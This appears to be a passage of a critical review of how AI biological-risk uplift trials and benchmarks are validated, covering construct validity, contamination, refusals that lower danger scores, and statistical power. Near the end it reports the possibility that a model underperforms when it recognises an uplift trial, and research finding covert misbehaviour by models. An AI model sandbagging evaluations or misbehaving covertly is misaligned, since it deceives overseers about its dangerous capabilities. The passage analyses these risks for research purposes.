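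The trial's results therefore apply more to beginners using mid-2025 models than to models in general. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, when much of the trial was over, and developers have released several generations of models since. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect future trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible, particularly for task 3, but it is a prediction about people's laboratory performance based on the accuracy of a model's answers, as in the 2023 evaluations. According to Transformer, the leading AI companies are reportedly investing in their own laboratory trials, which could test the prediction directly if the companies recruit enough participants and set tasks that more of them can finish.

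## The same doubts about ordinary language model benchmarks

Before anyone tested a chatbot for biological misuse, computer scientists had raised most of these problems about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare and advertise models.

### Hidden qualities and general ability

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought construct validity from the social sciences to software that makes decisions about people. This software often relies on qualities nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach argued that programmers tend to confuse the quality with whatever they measure in its place.

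Hospitals in the United States, for example, use software to find the patients who most need extra care. Many of these programs predict how much each patient's care will cost, but two equally ill patients can have very different costs if one has less access to care. In one program that researchers analysed, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black, far fewer than differences in health would suggest. Such software could choose the wrong patients even if it predicted costs perfectly. Similarly, the scores in a biology trial could be little evidence of who could carry out an attack, even if every written answer were graded correctly.

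Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for validity and treat validity as a matter of degree. Researchers often check a new measure against older ones, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement is reassuring only if the older ones are sound. For example, a risk score based on arrests will agree with other scores based on arrests, even though they all miss crimes that never led to an arrest. The RAND and OpenAI trials both had experts grade written work, so the agreement between their results can't show that written work is a good proxy.

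In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised benchmarks that researchers treated as tests of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which a Muppet visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues found the contents of two famous benchmarks about as arbitrary. The creators of GLUE, a test of language understanding, informally surveyed colleagues and chose tasks from the 30 proposals they received, partly on practical grounds such as licensing. In ImageNet, a test of object recognition, 45 percent of the pictures came from the United States and about 1 percent from China. People took a high score on either benchmark as evidence of much broader abilities than doing those tasks with that material.

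Average scores were also hard to interpret. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 percent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. The same problem arises within a single biological procedure. Suppose a procedure has five steps, and one person has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each step right. That person has about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5) of getting all five right. Another person who always gets four steps right and always fails the fifth also averages 80 percent, but can never complete the procedure.

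Raji and colleagues recommended testing concrete, well-defined tasks and argued that adding more tasks would not fix general benchmarks. OpenAI's five biology tasks were concrete in this sense, but readers mistakenly treated the scores as a measure of biological risk in general.

### GPT-4's exam scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised two objections in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil.

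One doubt was about contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the test questions in training. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 easy problems from before 2021 on a coding competition site, and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the old and new problems were equally hard for the model, the ten it solved would all be old ones by chance about once in 185,000 times. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September.

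OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each test question. This check could easily miss a question that appeared in the training data with different names and numbers. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that OpenAI's reported coding score used recent problems and that the bar exam was apparently new, so contamination was a weaker objection to the bar result than to many of the others.

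Their other objection, which applied even to a fresh exam, was that professional exams overemphasise subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and neglect practical skills that are harder to test. A lawyer's job, for example, involves more than answering bar exam questions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar point about laboratory skill in biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggested comparing models with professionals who have internet access, since people have it at work but not in exams. They thought studying professionals doing their real work with AI would be better still. Such a study is close to an uplift trial, and they proposed it ten months before OpenAI published one. They also wanted qualitative studies first, because nobody yet knew which numbers were worth collecting.

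Later work on the bar exam supported some of their doubts. Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* reported a researcher's finding that GPT-4's top 10 percent ranking may have been relative to people who had already failed at least once. A percentile, like an uplift ratio, depends heavily on the comparison group. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* found that GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on how researchers prompted it, and that worked examples that included the reasoning improved the score significantly. Compared with practising lawyers, GPT-4 did especially badly at writing essays. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, a researcher named Martinez described this kind of task as closer to a lawyer's daily work.

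### Anthropic's trouble with its own tests

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) described similar problems from a developer's perspective. One of its examples was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5 percent. Companies also used different prompting methods, which made their scores hard to compare, and some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct or had no correct answer.

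Anthropic's experience with BBQ, a test of social bias, is more useful for understanding the biology studies. BBQ gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 because they weren't answering the questions. The company was pleased with the scores until one of the test's developers, who worked there, asked whether the models were answering at all. Low danger scores can also result from models not answering, as may have happened in RAND's trial, where model A refused many detailed questions.

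Anthropic also listed four difficulties with red teaming for national security threats:

- The threats are complicated, and judging them takes sensitive knowledge of how real attackers might act.
- The work is "more art than science", with no standard process that would allow fair comparisons between models.
- Some testers need security clearances, which may prevent them from telling the developer what they found.
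- A model that produces legally controlled information could expose the people testing it to legal risk.

The lack of a standard process is the most damaging of these for Anthropic's findings on biology, published less than three months earlier. If the results depend on the skill and style of the testers, another group of experts might have reached a different conclusion after 150 hours with the same model. The July findings may still be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for describing the problem. But Amodei had based a forecast to the Senate on those findings, and senators needed to know how much the findings depended on who did the testing.

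### The biological form of each doubt

| Doubt | In ordinary benchmarks | In the 2023 biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exam versus job | GPT-4 did well on a bar exam, but lawyers' work is different | Experts graded written answers, but an attack also takes laboratory work |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Small formatting changes moved MMLU scores by about 5 percent | The hackathon's authors got every listed item from a model, but no participant did |
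| Contaminated questions | GPT-4 solved old coding problems and failed new ones | The hackathon team built its list from public sources that a model could have seen in training |
| Missing human comparison | Exam candidates had no internet access, unlike people at work | The MIT studies had no internet-only group |
| One score for many skills | Developers averaged results from unrelated tasks | RAND combined biology and operations into one viability score |

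Of these doubts, contamination changes the most when applied to biology. Memorised answers make an exam score misleading because the exam is supposed to predict how someone will handle new problems. An attacker following a known method doesn't need to solve new problems, so a memorised answer would help as much as a reasoned one. Comparison with an internet-only group already accounts for the same material being online. Contamination matters much more when someone uses a score on published material to judge whether a model could help create a new kind of weapon.

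Some of the influence between these writers is documented. Raji and colleagues cite Jacobs and Wallach. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Emily Bender, one of Raji's co-authors, with the point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots. Kapoor then co-wrote the marginal risk framework, which is the clearest personal link between the benchmark debate and the biology debate. But the framework took its six steps from computer security, not measurement theory.

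The other parallels in the table are only resemblances. Anyone who uses written questions to test a hidden ability is likely to run into these problems, and a critic could have learned from medical trials to ask for a comparison group.

### What is different about testing for danger

Horace He and the newsletter's authors could check GPT-4's coding ability within days because the problems were public, but outsiders can't do the same with OpenAI's biology tasks. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) asks a leading machine learning conference to set reproducibility standards for safety claims, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

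Secrecy does help validity in one way, by preventing contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor thought contamination could be ruled out only by writing a new exam for every model or keeping the questions entirely private. Publishing biology tasks so that others could repeat the test would risk contaminating it for the next model and spreading dangerous information. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Government AI safety institutes would privately register each study's plan and have independent experts review its methods before it starts.

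Developers also have less reason to investigate a refusal on a danger test, where it makes the model look safe, than on an ordinary benchmark, where it lowers the score. Newer models may hide ability in less obvious ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, and gives this as one possible reason for a dip in the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That is speculation about one result, but *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models. In those experiments, which did not concern biology, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation.

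A mistaken score on an ordinary benchmark mostly leads people to choose a worse product, but a mistaken danger score can lead a company to release a dangerous model or needlessly withhold useful help from biologists. OpenAI treated a missed danger as the worse error when it described its trial as a tripwire. Vaccaro and colleagues take the same view, and recommend at least 95 percent statistical power and lenient corrections for multiple comparisons.

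They also recommend replacing "no significant difference" with a test of whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The evaluator names the smallest gain that would matter, then checks whether the data rule it out. In RAND's trial, with both models combined and at the usual 5 percent significance level, the scores rule out an average gain of 0.8 points, which is 10 percent of the scale. They don't rule out a gain of 0.5 points, or a gain of 0.8 from model A alone. OpenAI's trial could not have ruled out a gain of 10 percent of its scale for experts, because the gain it observed for them was already almost that large.

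Vaccaro and colleagues' case for using a ratio as the main measure of uplift is less convincing. They argue partly that a ratio allows comparisons between different tasks and studies. Wagstaff had earlier called comparability across fields a mirage created by metrics with "the same range, but not the same meaning". Doubling a score on multiple-choice questions and doubling the number of people who finish an experiment both give a ratio of 2, but they have very different consequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) more cautiously advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

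### Peppin and colleagues on the biorisk literature

In June 2025, Peppin and colleagues published the final version of their review at the same fairness conference where *Measurement and Fairness* had appeared in 2021. The review makes similar criticisms but cites neither that paper nor Raji and colleagues, so this is another case of resemblance rather than demonstrated influence, although Kapoor was one of the review's 13 authors.

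The review covers two ways AI might increase biological risk. Language models might help people find information and plan an attack, and specialised biological tools might help them design harmful agents. For language models, its table lists four studies: the MIT class exercise, the RAND and OpenAI trials, and a test that Anthropic reported for its Claude 3 models. It does not list the hackathon or Meta's Llama 3 trial.

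Peppin and colleagues found the research immature, often speculative, and not always open about its methods. Anthropic, for instance, had reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without fully describing its method or whether the result was statistically significant. They also knew of no study that connected access to information with the later steps of an attack. They recommended three changes:

- study the whole chain from information to harm, with help from biologists and risk specialists;
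- pay more attention to models built or trained for biology than to all general-purpose models;
- base policy on more precise accounts of how AI could cause harm, and test those accounts under realistic conditions with proper controls.

These criticisms of method are sound, but they are hard to reconcile with the review's conclusion about risk. Peppin and colleagues concluded that access to current language models does not "meaningfully increase" the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with having the internet. Studies too weak to show that models are dangerous usually can't show that they are safe either. The review would have been easier to defend if it had stopped at its other claim, that the available evidence did not support popular fears.

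Peppin and colleagues' conclusion also changed little as models improved. The first version, from December 2024, cited OpenAI's view that its o1-preview and o1-mini models posed limited risk. The final version instead reported that OpenAI's newer "deep research" system had reached the company's medium risk level because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. It also quoted Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or exceed human performance on several biology benchmarks. Peppin and colleagues still called biological harm from AI a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but they warned against using their findings to dismiss the danger and called for continued testing of new models.

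Disagreement with this view has come more from later work than from direct replies. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whom Peppin and colleagues thank for feedback, told Rob Wiblin in a January 2026 interview that AI was already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability. A month later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that novices with general-purpose models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with an expert baseline.

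That result counts against the advice to concentrate on specialised models. It does not refute the advice to study the whole chain, because these were computer tasks, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed work. On the computer tasks, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. This is a good reason to include a model-only condition, which neither RAND nor OpenAI had. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend one for every uplift study because it helps show whether people add anything to the model's answer or just pass it on.

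### What 445 benchmarks had in common

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, carried out a much larger review of ordinary benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to screen the rest. Then 29 experts selected and assessed 445 papers. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

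| Feature | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measured | 78.2% |
| Measured something made up of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The figures are approximate, since two experts assessing the same paper often classified it differently. On the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the review's standards, the RAND and OpenAI trials were better than most benchmarks, because both compared groups of people and tested the differences statistically. The review did not cover tests that companies publish without formal peer review, such as OpenAI's trial.

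Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, and several would have changed the 2023 biology studies. Researchers who defined the construct precisely and measured its parts separately would have reported information, planning and practical skill as different abilities. They would also have found it harder to describe a test of written answers as a test of "biological threat creation". To measure only the intended quality, RAND would have had to account for refusals in its trial, and OpenAI for long answers in its study.

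To follow the recommendation to choose representative tasks, OpenAI's trial would have needed several tasks for each stage. Developers still neglect this recommendation. The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, had 20 participants and covered only one biological agent, which the developers chose partly because it would convince the widest range of stakeholders. An agent chosen to persuade is useful for a demonstration but represents the range of possible threats poorly.

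Bean and colleagues also ask researchers to justify their sample size, which would have exposed the low power of both trials before they began. They ask for an analysis of errors too, which Walsh wanted for RAND's failed plans. Finally, they recommend justifying each step from the definition to the claim, a standard the MIT class exercise could not have met.

Bean and colleagues' advice on reused questions and contamination would have made less difference, since RAND and OpenAI wrote new tasks and kept the details private. Their eight recommendations are for tests of models, where the model's own score is the result. None is to include an internet-only group, so a biology study could follow all eight and still be unable to measure uplift.

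### Validity theory in danger testing since 2026

Researchers have recently begun to apply this theory directly to dangerous capabilities. *The Evaluation Differential* draws explicitly on Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Jacobs and Wallach. It separates three questions: whether a test measures the intended property, whether the test resembles real use, and which conclusions the results support. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similar framework to grade evidence that AI systems could escape human control. It leaves out comparison with an accepted standard because none exists, the same problem that led Cronbach and Meehl to the idea of construct validity.

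*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38 percent based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68 percent tested single exchanges with a model. RAND's seven weeks of work was more realistic by comparison. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks have the usual faults of benchmarks and the added difficulty that what counts as safe depends on context and values. This is less of a problem in biology, where an experiment either works or doesn't, but it still applies when someone has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

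*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for what a model knows about chemical and biological risks, how reliably it refuses and how serious its harmful answers are, because models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they refused. This avoids the problem of a single score, but no people take part, so it can't measure uplift. The paper also cites RAND's red-team study, by Mouton and colleagues, as showing that language models make attack planning easier, but the study did not find this.

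Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to offering a way to check the proxies themselves. They propose measuring how similar harmless tasks are to one another and to the dangerous task, then testing whether scores on one harmless task predict scores on others. Their example of a passing standard is that the proxy should explain more than 25 percent of the variation in results on a similar task, or a correlation of about 0.5. This would be a real improvement on the 2023 evaluations, but it is still a weak standard for deciding whether to release a model. A proxy could pass while leaving nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody could check it against the dangerous task itself.
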